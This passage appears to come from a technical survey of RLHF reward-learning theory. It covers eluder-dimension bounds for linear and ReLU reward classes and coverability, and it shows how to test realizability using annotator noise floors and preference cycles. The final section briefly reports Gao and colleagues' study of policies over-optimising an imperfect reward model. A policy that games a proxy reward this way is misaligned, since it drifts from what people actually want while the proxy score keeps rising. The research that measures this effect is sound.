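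To bound the number of rounds with error above $\epsilon$, we keep $K$ lists of inputs, where $K$ is $\rho/\epsilon^2$ rounded up. Whenever $r_t$ is off by more than $\epsilon$ at $z_t$, we add $z_t$ to a list on which the squared errors of $r_t$ sum to at most $\epsilon^2$. Such a list always exists, since otherwise the squared errors over all the lists would exceed $K\epsilon^2\ge\rho$. Each list satisfies the definition of an eluder sequence with $r^\circ=r^*$, so it has at most $d_E$ entries. The number of rounds with error above $\epsilon$ is therefore at most $K d_E$, or about $\rho\,d_E/\epsilon^2$. So the $k$-th largest error is at most about $\sqrt{\rho\,d_E/k}$, and adding these up over $T$ rounds gives a regret of order $\sqrt{d_E\,\rho\,T}$.

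The argument uses realizability twice. The optimistic step requires the true reward to be in the set, and the true reward can serve as $r^\circ$ only if it is in $\mathcal R$.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this type for comparisons. When the effect of each action is known, as it is when a policy appends a token to a text, their bound reduces to order

$$H\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\bar d\;T\,\log(|\mathcal R|T/\delta)} ,$$

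where $H$ is the range of the reward, $\kappa$ is the earlier factor for the flat parts of the link, and $\bar d$ is the eluder dimension of a slightly larger class at accuracy $1/\sqrt T$. The size of the class still matters, and the eluder dimension multiplies its logarithm.

### The cost of an unknown zero point

The class has to be larger because the learner can't determine the zero point of the reward from comparisons. In the algorithms of Wang and colleagues, every comparison involves the same reference response, so the learner can only learn the difference between each response's reward and the reference response's reward. They therefore add every function $r+c$ to the class, where $r\in\mathcal R$ and $c$ is a constant between $-H$ and 0.

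For a linear class, the constant acts as one more feature, and $d$ becomes $d+1$ in the bound. For a general class with rewards between 0 and $H$, they prove only that

$$d_E(\overline{\mathcal R},\epsilon)\le\frac{216\,H}{\epsilon}\;d_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon/2)^{1.5} ,$$

where $\overline{\mathcal R}$ is the enlarged class. If the original dimension is 100, $H=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this allows 21.6 million. The proof takes a long eluder sequence for $\overline{\mathcal R}$ and sorts its constants into narrow bins. Inputs whose constants share a bin nearly form an eluder sequence for $\mathcal R$, so there can't be many more than $d_E$ of them. The bins must be only about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d_E}$ wide, since small discrepancies accumulate along the sequence, which makes about $H\sqrt{d_E}/\epsilon$ bins. This is an upper bound, and the true increase may be much smaller.

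Realizability allows a separate shift $b(x)$ for each prompt. If the reward class included all of these shifts, its eluder dimension would be at least the number of prompts, because rewards on earlier prompts don't determine the shift for a new one. It is better to apply the definition to reward differences between two responses to the same prompt, where $b(x)$ cancels. For a linear head, these differences are linear in $\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')$, which still has $d$ entries.

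### The linear head

For linear scores $\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$ with $\|\theta\|\le B$ and features of length at most 1, Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension is at most of order $d\log(B/\epsilon)$. They also show that it is at least of that order for the full class on the unit ball.

The logarithm is easiest to see with a single feature. Let $r^\circ=0$. A surprise at $\phi_i$ then requires a weight $\theta_i$ with $|\theta_i\phi_i|>\epsilon$ and $\theta_i^2\sum_{j<i}\phi_j^2\le\epsilon^2$, so $\phi_i^2$ must exceed the sum of all earlier squares. The squares must roughly double at each step, from just above $(\epsilon/B)^2$ up to 1. With $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the longest such sequence has 15 steps. Using each of $d$ perpendicular directions in turn gives a sequence of length $15d$.

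For $d=4{,}096$, the expression $d\log(B/\epsilon)$ is about 19,000, and the construction just described gives about 61,000. Both are much smaller than the number of possible responses to a prompt, but the guarantee still isn't useful in practice. With a reward range of 1, an average regret of 0.1, $\log|\mathcal R|=45{,}000$ as before and all unspecified constants set to 1, the bound of Wang and colleagues requires about 7 trillion comparisons.

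### One ReLU unit

Now pass the linear score through a ReLU:

$$r_{\theta,b}(\phi)=\max\{0,\langle\theta,\phi\rangle+b\},\qquad \|\theta\|^2+b^2\le B^2 .$$

This class has only one more parameter than the linear one, and its covering numbers are similar. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that when $\phi$ can be any point of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions,

$$d_E\ge\Big(\frac{B}{4\epsilon}\Big)^{d/2}\qquad\text{for } 0<\epsilon<B/4 .$$

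Their proof finds many inputs that a ReLU unit can switch on one at a time. Take $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. For each point $u$ on the unit sphere, define

$$r_u(\phi)=0.6\,\max\{0,\langle u,\phi\rangle-0.98\} .$$

This belongs to the class, because its squared norm is $0.36\,(1+0.98^2)\approx0.71$. At $u$ itself the score is $0.6\times0.02=0.012$, which exceeds $\epsilon$. At another point $v$ of the sphere, the score is zero whenever $\langle u,v\rangle\le0.98$, which is equivalent to $u$ and $v$ being at least 0.2 apart, since $\|u-v\|^2=2-2\langle u,v\rangle$.

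Suppose a set of points on the sphere are all at least 0.2 apart, and the true reward is zero everywhere. The points form an eluder sequence in any order, because at each new point $u$, the reward $r_u$ matches the true reward at every earlier point but differs from it by 0.012 at $u$. Even after seeing the true reward at a million of these points, a learner can't tell whether the reward at the next one is zero or differs from zero by 0.012.

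It remains to count the points. Keep adding points until no more fit. Every place on the sphere is then within 0.2 of a chosen point, so round caps of radius 0.2 around the chosen points cover the sphere. In ten dimensions, one cap covers about one part in 15 million of the surface, so there are at least 15 million points. The theorem's formula gives $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, which is safely below this. (In very low dimensions the formula can overstate what this packing provides. In one dimension the sphere consists of two points, not five.)

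At $d=4{,}096$ the bound is $5^{4096}$, about $10^{2863}$, compared with about 19,000 for a linear class. Even if we ignore errors smaller than $\epsilon=0.2$, a fifth of the largest possible weight norm, the bound is about $10^{198}$. Regret can't exceed a constant per round, so a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d_E\,\rho\,T}$ is vacuous until $T$ is larger than $d_E$.

### What carries over to transformers

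Enlarging a class never lowers its eluder dimension, because the old inputs and rewards still satisfy the definition. So if a reward model can represent all the functions $r_u$ on some set of features, the lower bound for that set also applies to the model.

A linear head on frozen features doesn't contain single-ReLU functions, so the linear bound applies. A small ReLU network on a frozen embedding, like the models Sun and colleagues analyse, does contain them if its norm bounds are loose enough. A fully trainable transformer with ReLU layers can probably come close if most of its weights are set so that one unit in a late layer determines the score, but this would need its own proof because residual connections and normalisation also affect the result.

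The packing argument also requires the inputs to fill the sphere. A reward model's inputs are the features of actual texts, which may occupy only a small part of the space. If they filled the unit ball of a $k$-dimensional subspace, the bound would hold with $k$ in place of $d$. At $k=20$, the bound is still about 95 trillion.

The argument also works when the texts' features don't fill a region of feature space. Suppose features have length 1, so that $\langle u,v\rangle$ is their cosine similarity. If no two texts in a collection have similarity above 0.98, each text has a unit that is on for it and off for all the others, so the whole collection is an eluder sequence at $\epsilon=0.01$. A developer could therefore compute a lower bound for a particular checkpoint and pool of responses by adding texts one at a time and skipping any whose similarity to one already chosen is above 0.98. If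 this selected a million responses, the dimension would be at least a million. If the features of all texts instead lie in a narrow cone, with similarities above 0.98, the construction gives no useful bound at this $\epsilon$, though it could still work at a smaller one.

Li and colleagues note that the eluder dimension can't exceed either the number of inputs or the number of functions in the class minus one. These limits are too large to be useful for a full transformer, because the earlier examples had $10^{4{,}699}$ texts and about $10^{34\text{ billion}}$ functions. For a fixed pool of 100,000 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, the dimension is at most 1.6 million. But a regret bound based on that number would require more comparisons than there are responses in the pool, so the learner might as well estimate each score separately.

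### Smoother activations

The ReLU construction depends on the flat part of the unit, where changing the weights slightly has no effect on the score. If the activation always has a slope between $\mu>0$ and $M$, Li and colleagues give an upper bound of order

$$d\,\frac{M^2}{\mu^2}\log\frac{BM}{\epsilon} .$$

The condition need only hold over the range of inputs the unit receives. Softplus, $\log(1+e^s)$, is a smooth version of ReLU. If its input stays between $-1$ and $1$, its largest slope is $e$ times its smallest, which multiplies the linear bound by about 7.4. If the input ranges from $-10$ to $10$, the factor is about 485 million. Softplus is much closer to a ReLU over this wider range, but the bound is still proportional to $d$ rather than exponential in it.

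This result doesn't settle the question for transformers. Many use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth but have zero slope at one negative input and almost zero slope at very negative inputs, so the theorem gives no bound for them over their full range. The theorem also covers only a single unit applied to a linear score, whereas a network with several layers can combine smooth units into functions with isolated peaks.

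### A small dimension without a linear class

One might conclude that only linear classes, or classes that are linear apart from an activation, have a small eluder dimension. Li and colleagues disprove this with parities. Describe each response by $d$ yes/no properties, coded $-1$ for yes and $+1$ for no. For each set $S$ of properties, let

$$r_S(z)=\prod_{i\in S}z_i ,$$

which is $+1$ if the response has an even number of the properties in $S$ and $-1$ otherwise. There are $2^d$ of these rewards, but their eluder dimension is at most $d$.

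Suppose there are three properties, and the learner knows the scores of a response with only properties 1 and 2 and a response with only properties 2 and 3. For any $S$, the product of these scores is the score of a response with only properties 1 and 3, because property 2 contributes the same factor to both scores and cancels, so this third response can't surprise the learner. In general, if we write each response as a vector with 1 for yes and 0 for no, a new response can be a surprise only if it isn't a sum of earlier ones modulo 2. At most $d$ responses can be independent in this sense.

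Writing all the parities as a single non-decreasing function of a linear score would take at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features, while the eluder dimension of the class is at most $d$. For 20 properties, that is at least 1,023 features, compared with an eluder dimension of at most 20.

Parities are an unlikely model of human preferences, since changing any one property in $S$ reverses the score. But they show that a developer can't infer a large eluder dimension from nonlinearity alone. The dimension also counts observations, not the computation needed to use them, so it doesn't indicate whether gradient descent could find the right parity.

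### When a large dimension overstates the difficulty

The regret bound is an upper bound, so a large eluder dimension may mean only that this method of proof gives a loose bound. In the example with response lengths, the dimension was 1,000 for 1,000 possible lengths. But a learner who sees exact scores can find the minimum length in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the range.

In *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023) construct a class for which the gap is arbitrarily large. The learner picks points on a circle and sees noisy rewards. Each reward function is linear over the part of the circle that contains its best point. On a semicircle elsewhere, it may take the value $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at each of $N$ points. The eluder dimension is at least $N$, because the learner can't predict the value at one of these points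 from the values at the others. But none of them is the best point, so the learner doesn't need to know their values.

To take advantage of this, Brukhim and colleagues define the dissimilarity dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of candidate rewards, each with its own best response, in which every earlier response scores about equally badly under every later reward. In the circle example, it is at most 16 for any $N$, and their bound on the regret of least-squares algorithms doesn't depend on $N$. Similarly, for a reward model, it may not matter which of two incoherent answers is worse. These results are for observed rewards, so applying them to comparisons would take further work.

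For ReLU units, however, the difficulty is partly real. Brukhim and colleagues find that the dissimilarity dimension of the ReLU class also grows exponentially with the number of inputs $n$. They also cite a theorem by Dong, Yang and Ma about one-layer ReLU networks that doesn't rely on an upper bound. The theorem implies that a learner needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-(n-2)}$ rounds before its average regret starts to vanish. For $n=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is $10^{16}$ rounds.

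The reason is that the true reward might itself be one of the functions $r_u$, which are zero everywhere except near $u$, so trying other responses gives no hint of where $u$ is. A question with one correct short answer and no credit for near misses has a reward like this. Random guessing would take an enormous number of attempts, but a pretrained language model may already give the correct answer a reasonable probability. The worst-case theorems don't account for this prior knowledge.

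### What recent guarantees use instead

The online guarantees from 2025 use related measures, and their explicit bounds are for linear classes. Chen and colleagues say that their result for the SE-POPO algorithm extends beyond the linear case through the generalised eluder coefficient, a measure from *A Posterior Sampling Framework for Interactive Decision Making* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022).

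The coefficient is roughly the smallest number $d_G$ for which, over any run of the algorithm,

$$\text{total error on new responses}\;\le\;\sqrt{d_G\times\text{total squared error on earlier responses}}$$

plus lower-order terms. The right-hand total adds up, for every round, the squared errors of that round's reward on all previous rounds. If these are at most $\rho$ per round, the bound is again of order $\sqrt{d_G\,\rho\,T}$. This measure is more flexible, because it directly limits the quantity that the proof needs instead of counting individual surprises. But to use it for a transformer, someone would have to bound $d_G$ for that transformer's reward class, and the general theorem doesn't do this.

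Feng and Fu use the Bellman eluder dimension. The functions in their class predict the value of each step in a sequence, such as a partly written response. The Bellman residual is the difference between that prediction and the sum of the immediate reward and the next step's predicted value. The dimension counts surprises in these residuals, and each surprise can be a residual averaged over the situations a policy reaches. This can make the count smaller, since errors in situations that policies almost never reach hardly affect the average.

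Their regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{d\,T\beta_{\mathcal G}}$, where $d$ is now the Bellman eluder dimension and $\beta_{\mathcal G}$ includes the logarithm of the class's bracketing number. The bound assumes realizability and completeness, which means that a one-step update of any function in the class is also in the class. Because the algorithm samples from a posterior distribution, they first enlarge the class to include every posterior that could arise. They bound the dimension of the enlarged class when the original is linear, but warn that regret may grow linearly in $T$ for finite classes, and leave other classes to future work. They call their result the first eluder-type regret bound for RLHF, although the 2023 theorem of Wang and colleagues already gave one.

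### Coverability

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, by measuring the policies instead of the rewards. The coverability of a policy class $\Pi$ is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sup_{x,a}\ \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is any distribution over responses for each prompt. It is small if one distribution covers everything that any policy in the class might favour. The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$. For a given prompt, the best $\mu$ is proportional to the highest probability that any policy gives each response, so the coefficient for that prompt is

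$$\sum_a\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(a\mid x) .$$

If all the policies choose among the same ten responses, coverability is at most 10, even if the reward class has a huge eluder dimension. If each policy always gives a single response that no other policy gives, coverability equals the number of policies. So it doesn't help with the packed sphere when policies can choose any single point.

The Kullback–Leibler penalty bounds $C_{\text{cov}}$ however large the network is. If rewards have a range of $R_{\max}$, the closed-form policy multiplies the reference probability of any response by at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Taking $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shows that $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most this factor. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is about 22,000, far below $10^{2863}$.

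The trade-off is a more modest target. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most 1 in 45,000 under the regularised optimum, so the algorithm no longer has to find every isolated peak. The factor grows quickly, reaching about $5\times10^{21}$ at $R_{\max}=5$ and $\beta=0.1$. The guarantee also requires the policy class to contain the regularised optimal policy, and it still depends on the logarithm of the size of that class. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the reward range, a problem that SE-POPO avoids.

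### Staying near the checkpoint

If fine-tuning barely changes the weights, the reward model may stay close to its linearisation around the checkpoint $w_0$. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the score at $w_0$ with respect to all $p$ trainable weights. The linearised class has $p$ features, so the bound of order $p\log(B/\epsilon)$ is far too large to be useful for a model with billions of weights. But if the gradients vary mainly in a few directions, the learner soon runs out of inputs on which its predictions could still be wrong by more than $\epsilon$.

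An effective dimension makes this precise. One version is the information gain, the largest value over any $N$ inputs of

$$\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N g(z_i)g(z_i)^\top\Big) ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale below which variation counts as negligible. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that the eluder dimension is equivalent to this quantity in classes that are linear in possibly infinitely many features.

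Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of the sum is $10^6/j^2$ for the most informative million inputs. The information gain is then about 1,600, even if the model has seven billion weights. If the million gradients were instead perpendicular and of length 1, the gain would be about 350,000. Both cases can occur with the same number of weights, so a developer would have to estimate the eigenvalues from gradients at the actual checkpoint.

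The linearisation must also stay accurate throughout training, including on new responses that the policy generates. Realizability must now hold for the linearised class, which means that the difference between $r^*$ and the checkpoint's score must be linear in the checkpoint's gradients, with a weight change small enough for the approximation to hold.

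## Checking realizability against preference data

Preference data can show that a small reward class leaves out the true reward. Showing this is much harder for a class as large as a fully trainable transformer, and no dataset can show that a class contains the true reward exactly. Developers can measure how far a fitted reward model is from the annotators' preferences if two people have labelled some of the same pairs.

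### One label per pair

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which no learner can tell whether realizability holds. The class contains a single function, which predicts 1/2 for every input. A coin toss decides how the labels are generated. If it lands heads, every label is a fair coin flip, and 1/2 is the correct prediction. If it lands tails, each input has a fixed label of 0 or 1, chosen at random beforehand, and the function has a squared error of 1/4 on every input.

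As long as no input occurs twice, the labels look like independent coin flips in both cases. With $N$ samples from $M$ equally likely inputs, the probability of a repeat is about $N^2/(2M)$, which is 0.005 for 100,000 samples from $10^{12}$ inputs. No learner could then guess which case it was in correctly more than 50.25% of the time.

Under Bradley–Terry, fixed labels would require infinite reward differences, but moderate differences cause the same problem. Suppose each response belongs to only one pair, and a coin toss again determines whether each pair's true reward difference is 3 or −3. Annotators then pick the better response 95% of the time, but a dataset with one label per pair looks the same as it would if all responses had equal rewards.

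This is a worst case because the rewards follow no pattern. If similar pairs have similar labels, a larger reward model could learn the pattern and predict new labels better than chance, which would show that the constant class doesn't contain the true reward. If the larger model does no better than chance, that proves little, since there may be a pattern it didn't learn.

A second label for the same pair removes the difficulty. Two annotators agree about 91% of the time if the reward difference is 3 or −3, but 50% of the time if it is zero. Jiang notes that his result doesn't apply to a learner who can draw several labels for one input. In reinforcement learning, this requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is often possible only in a simulator, but with preference data the developer can ask another annotator.

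The developer also has to decide what counts as the same input. Suppose half the annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and half always prefer the longer. If the input is the prompt and the two answers, the preference probability is 1/2 and the constant class is right, but if the input also includes the annotator's identity, it determines every label and the constant class is wrong. Jiang uses a similar two-context example to show that realizability can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the problem, even when the data and the fitted function stay the same.

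### Classes that can fit any labels

To refute a class with many functions, a developer has to show that all of them are wrong. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) studies when this is possible without assumptions about the data distribution. The paper looks for a lower bound on the class's best loss, the lowest expected loss of any function in it. A method is valid if its bound is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution. A method that reports infinity with probability $\alpha$ and zero otherwise is valid but useless, so a useful method must report a positive bound with probability noticeably greater than $\alpha$.

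The answer depends mainly on the interpolation capacity, which is the largest sample that some function in the class fits with zero loss. If the capacity is below $N$, the lowest training loss is positive, and $\alpha$ times that loss is a valid bound. For example, a lowest training loss of 0.2 with $\alpha=0.05$ gives a bound of 0.01. For bounded losses, a sharper version of the bound comes close to the training loss. With $N=100{,}000$ comparisons, a reward head on 4,096 features usually has a capacity below $N$.

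If the capacity is far above $N^2$, every valid method is nearly useless. Müller and colleagues prove that for any $M\ge N$, a valid bound $\hat L$ from $N$ points satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\hat L>\text{lowest average loss on } M \text{ points}\big)\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{N^2}{2M}.$$

Suppose we draw $N$ points at random, with replacement, from a collection of $M$ real data points. The sample is indistinguishable from $N$ fresh data points unless it repeats a point, which happens with probability at most $N^2/(2M)$. If some function in the class fits all $M$ points, the class's best loss on the collection is zero, so a valid method must report zero on such samples with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It must therefore report zero on real data with probability at least $1-\alpha-N^2/(2M)$.

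Suppose a reward model with 7 billion weights can fit any labels on 7 billion unrelated pairs. With 10,000 comparisons, the term added to $\alpha$ is 0.007, so at $\alpha=0.05$ a valid method reports a positive bound at most 5.7% of the time, however bad the class is. With 100,000 comparisons, the added term is 0.71 and the limit rises to 76%, so the theorem rules out much less. The capacity of one label per weight is only a guess. If the weights are 16-bit, they hold 112 billion bits in total, so the model can fit arbitrary labels on at most 112 billion pairs. At that capacity, the added term for 100,000 comparisons would be 0.045.

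When a class's capacity is between $N$ and $N^2$, whether data can refute realizability depends on the class, as two regression examples by Müller and colleagues show. The first class contains all functions that take at most $m$ different values. With 100,000 points, any such function would almost certainly give two of them the same value, even if $m$ is around a billion. A developer can therefore refute the class if all the observed values differ. The second class is linear. With 100,000 points and 10 million Gaussian features, a valid method reports a positive bound with probability at most $\alpha+0.05$, although the class's capacity of 10 million is far below $N^2$. Where transformers belong in this range is unknown.

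A positive best loss would not be enough to refute realizability, because annotators are inconsistent. If they prefer one of two responses 73% of the time, ranking the two by the true reward contradicts 27% of the labels. The developer has to show that the class's best loss exceeds the noise floor, which is the loss that remains even for a predictor that outputs the true preference probabilities. The impossibility result still applies, since a bound that is almost always zero will almost never exceed the noise floor. But the positive result for small classes is no longer enough to refute realizability, because the loss it certifies could be entirely noise.

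### Estimating the noise floor

Let $p^*$ be the true preference probability for a pair, $q$ the reward model's prediction and $y$ a label that the model did not see in training. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(q-y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(q-p^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[p^*(1-p^*)\big].$$

The last term is the noise floor. Two independent labels for the same pair differ with probability $2p^*(1-p^*)$, so the floor is half the rate at which annotators disagree.

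For example, suppose two annotators disagree on 34% of pairs, so the floor is 0.17. If the reward model's squared error on held-out pairs is 0.20, the remaining 0.03 is the average of $(q-p^*)^2$, which corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$ in the predicted probability. A model that scored all responses equally would have a squared error of 0.25, so this model achieves 0.05 of the possible 0.08 reduction.

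The developer can get the same estimate by averaging $(q-y)(q-y')$ over pairs with two labels $y$ and $y'$. For a given pair, the two factors are independent and each averages to $q-p^*$, so their product averages to $(q-p^*)^2$. Jiang describes a similar method in reinforcement learning, called double sampling. The developer can also average the product separately for each type of pair. An overall average of 0.03 could come from an error of 0.17 on every pair, or from an error of 0.55 on one pair in ten and none on the rest.

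Sampling error matters because the excess is small. With 1,000 doubly labelled pairs, the standard error of the floor is about 0.0075, a quarter of the excess in the example.

The fitted reward belongs to the class, so the class's best squared error is also at most 0.03 above the floor. This is evidence for approximate realizability, meaning that some function in the class predicts preferences with a typical error of 0.17 or less on pairs like these. Müller and colleagues give a confidence bound for this kind of upper estimate, which adds 0.012 to the measured loss with 10,000 held-out pairs and 95% confidence. The fit is less impressive in units of reward. The typical error of this fitted model's reward differences is at least 0.69, because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4.

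### What the second labels must satisfy

The two labels must be independent given the pair. If the second annotator copies the first on one pair in ten, the disagreement rate falls from 34% to 30.6% and the estimated floor to 0.153. The apparent excess then rises from 0.03 to 0.047, even though the reward model is no worse.

The second labels must also come from the same population of annotators as the labels used to measure the held-out loss. Trained experts may disagree less than crowd workers, so using their disagreement rate for crowd labels would make the floor too low. The pairs labelled twice should be a random sample of the held-out pairs. If the developer collects second labels only for difficult pairs, the floor will be too high and may hide a real excess in the held-out loss.

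Two labels from the same person measure that person's consistency and miss disagreement between annotators. In the example where half the annotators always prefer the shorter answer, one person's labels never differ, so the floor is 0, while labels from two random annotators differ half the time, so the floor is 0.25. The 0.25 floor is the right one if $r^*$ is meant to describe the pooled population.

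Developers more often report accuracy or log loss, and two labels per pair aren't enough to determine the best possible value of either. If the two labels disagree on 34% of pairs, annotators as a whole might be evenly split on 68% of pairs and unanimous on the rest, or split 78 to 22 on every pair. The best possible accuracy is 66% in the first case and 78% in the second, and the lowest possible log loss is about 0.47 nats in the first and 0.52 in the second. A reward model with 66% accuracy could therefore be at the maximum or 12 points below it.

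### From one reward model to its class

The excess of 0.03 is for one fitted reward, and the class may contain a better one. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, explain why held-out error can't show whether it does. They study learners that come close to the best function in a class if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. Suppose a learner should come within 0.01 of the best function's error on Gaussian inputs, and its held-out error is 0.25. Either the inputs were Gaussian and every function in the class has an error of at least 0.24, or they weren't and the learner may have missed a nearly perfect function. Reward model training could likewise miss a good function because of poor optimisation or too few comparisons.

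Rubinfeld and Vasilyan look for tests of the inputs that show when a user can trust the learner. They find one for halfspaces, which predict yes or no from the sign of a linear score, much as a reward head ranks two responses. The test compares averages of products of the features with the values expected if the features were Gaussian. For $n$ features and accuracy $\epsilon$, it takes roughly $n^{1/\epsilon^4}$ steps. They report that follow-up work has reduced the exponent to about $1/\epsilon^2$, but with 4,096 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, even the improved version needs about $10^{361}$ steps. For some other classes, they prove that any test of this kind takes time exponential in $n$.

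Realizability is simpler to check for a linear head, because its log loss is convex in the weights and an optimiser can find the lowest training loss to high accuracy. On average, this minimum is no higher than the class's best loss, because the fit adapts to the sample. Suppose the minimum is 0.55 nats on 100,000 comparisons, and annotators disagree on 34% of pairs. The noise floor is then at most 0.52 nats. If the sampling errors are well below 0.03, no head on these features predicts as well as the true probabilities do, so either $r^*$ is outside $\mathcal R_{\text{head}}$ or the Bradley–Terry link is wrong.

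The same check is useless for a network that can drive its training loss close to zero, even with second labels. If the network can reproduce any preference probabilities on $M$ unrelated pairs, the argument with the artificial distribution still applies, because the developer's pairs could have come from a set of $M$ pairs that some function in the class fits perfectly. Second labels can show how wrong one fitted reward is, but other settings of the network's weights might give a better one.

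### Comparing reward models of different sizes

No predictor can have an expected loss below the noise floor, so any predictor's held-out loss gives an upper estimate of the floor. A developer can use this to refute a small class without second labels. They could train only the head, then fine-tune the whole network on the same comparisons. If the full network's held-out log loss is clearly below the lowest training loss of any head, the full network predicts better than every reward in $\mathcal R_{\text{head}}$. This could not happen if that class contained the true reward and the Bradley–Terry link were correct.

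In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Wang and colleagues of earlier sections) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The models' reward classes are not strictly nested, because each size starts from different pretrained weights.

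On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy improved with both model size and the amount of data. The smaller models therefore had room for improvement, but this could be due to their size, their pretrained weights or their training. The results on twelve other test sets were more varied:

| Test labels | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed answers (3 sets) | Loss fell at every size |
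| Answers with a checkable solution (6 sets) | Loss fell on all sets at 72 billion parameters, on a few at 7 billion and on none at 1.5 billion |
| Opinions of people or GPT-4 (3 sets) | Loss did not fall at any size |

The second row suggests that judging correctness takes a larger model, but the models were trained on votes and tested on correctness, so a small model may have learned to predict votes well and still done badly on the test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss rose on some of the harder sets.

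The opinion tests are harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't estimate a noise floor for them. The losses could be flat because the models had reached the floor, because StackExchange voters want different things from the test annotators, or because none of the classes contains the annotators' reward. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation and examine style by adding four features to the score difference: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the human labels, though not on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help, and they leave open why.

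They also find that the models' choices correlate more strongly with length than the human labels do, and conclude that the models rely too much on style. But a perfect reward model could show the same pattern, because noise in the labels weakens their correlation with any feature. If annotators depart from the majority view at random on 22% of pairs, their labels correlate with length only about 56% as strongly as the majority view does. A better check is to average $(y-q)$ times the difference in length over held-out pairs. The expected value is zero if $q=p^*$, and the check needs only one label per pair.

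A plateau in the training loss does not necessarily mean that a class has reached its limit. The 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, so anyone who had stopped at 12 million would have underestimated what the class could do. The models also quickly reached 82% accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, while accuracy on the other pairs began at 57% and rose slowly throughout training. Many of the early errors came from incomplete training, since later weights of the same network corrected them.

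### Separating class failure from other causes

An excess over the noise floor has several possible causes, and a developer can investigate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Check | Informative result | What the result refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more comparisons of the same kind | Held-out loss falls | The earlier loss was the limit of the class |
| Train for longer or with other random seeds | Training loss falls | The earlier run had found the best fit |
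| Train on old and new kinds of response together | One reward reaches the floor on both | The class was to blame for errors on the new kind |
| Compare the two directions of preference cycles | One direction is more common | One reward with the Bradley–Terry link explains the labels |
| Train a larger class on the same pairs | Held-out loss is below the smaller class's best loss | The smaller class contains $r^*$, if the link is correct |

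The third check is for shifted data. A reward model trained on short answers may fail on long ones even though another function in the class handles both. If models trained on each kind of response separately fit well but a model trained on both together does not, the class may contain no function that fits both. The developer should first check that the same population labelled both sets, because two populations could have different rewards.

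The fourth check can reveal link misspecification. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) measures how often an AI judge's comparisons form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But noise also produces cycles. If three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and annotators follow Bradley–Terry perfectly, about 13% of labelled triples form a cycle.

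A sharper test uses the fact that the odds multiply under Bradley–Terry. For any three rewards,

$$P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)=P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C).$$

The two directions are therefore equally likely, whatever the reward class. In the earlier example, half the annotators assign rewards 0, 2 and 4 to A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. If a different random annotator labels each comparison, one direction is about 1.7 times as common as the other, and around 630 labelled triples would give an expected difference of three standard errors. If the same annotator labels all three comparisons in a triple, the two directions are equally common again, since each person follows Bradley–Terry. Running the test both with different annotators and with the same annotator can show whether pooling caused the failure. To combine results from many triples, the developer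 can choose a direction for each triple in advance, for example from the order of the reward model's scores.

To rank language models reliably, Huang and colleagues rephrase each prompt several ways, discard versions whose comparisons contain too many cycles, and fit a ranking to the rest. That may make a ranking more stable, but a developer who filtered preference data this way before testing realizability would discard evidence against it.

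Checking for preference cycles doesn't detect some link failures, including a link of the wrong shape. A logistic link has the wrong shape if, for example, annotators sometimes click at random. To test for this, the developer can replace the logistic formula with a flexible increasing curve that maps score differences to probabilities. If this removes the excess loss, the shape of the link is a plausible cause, but the test isn't conclusive because a reward class that leaves out $r^*$ can also give poorly calibrated probabilities.

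### Simulated annotators

When another reward model supplies the labels, the true preference probabilities and the noise floor are known. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this approach in 2022 to study what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human annotators. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean rule for its effect.

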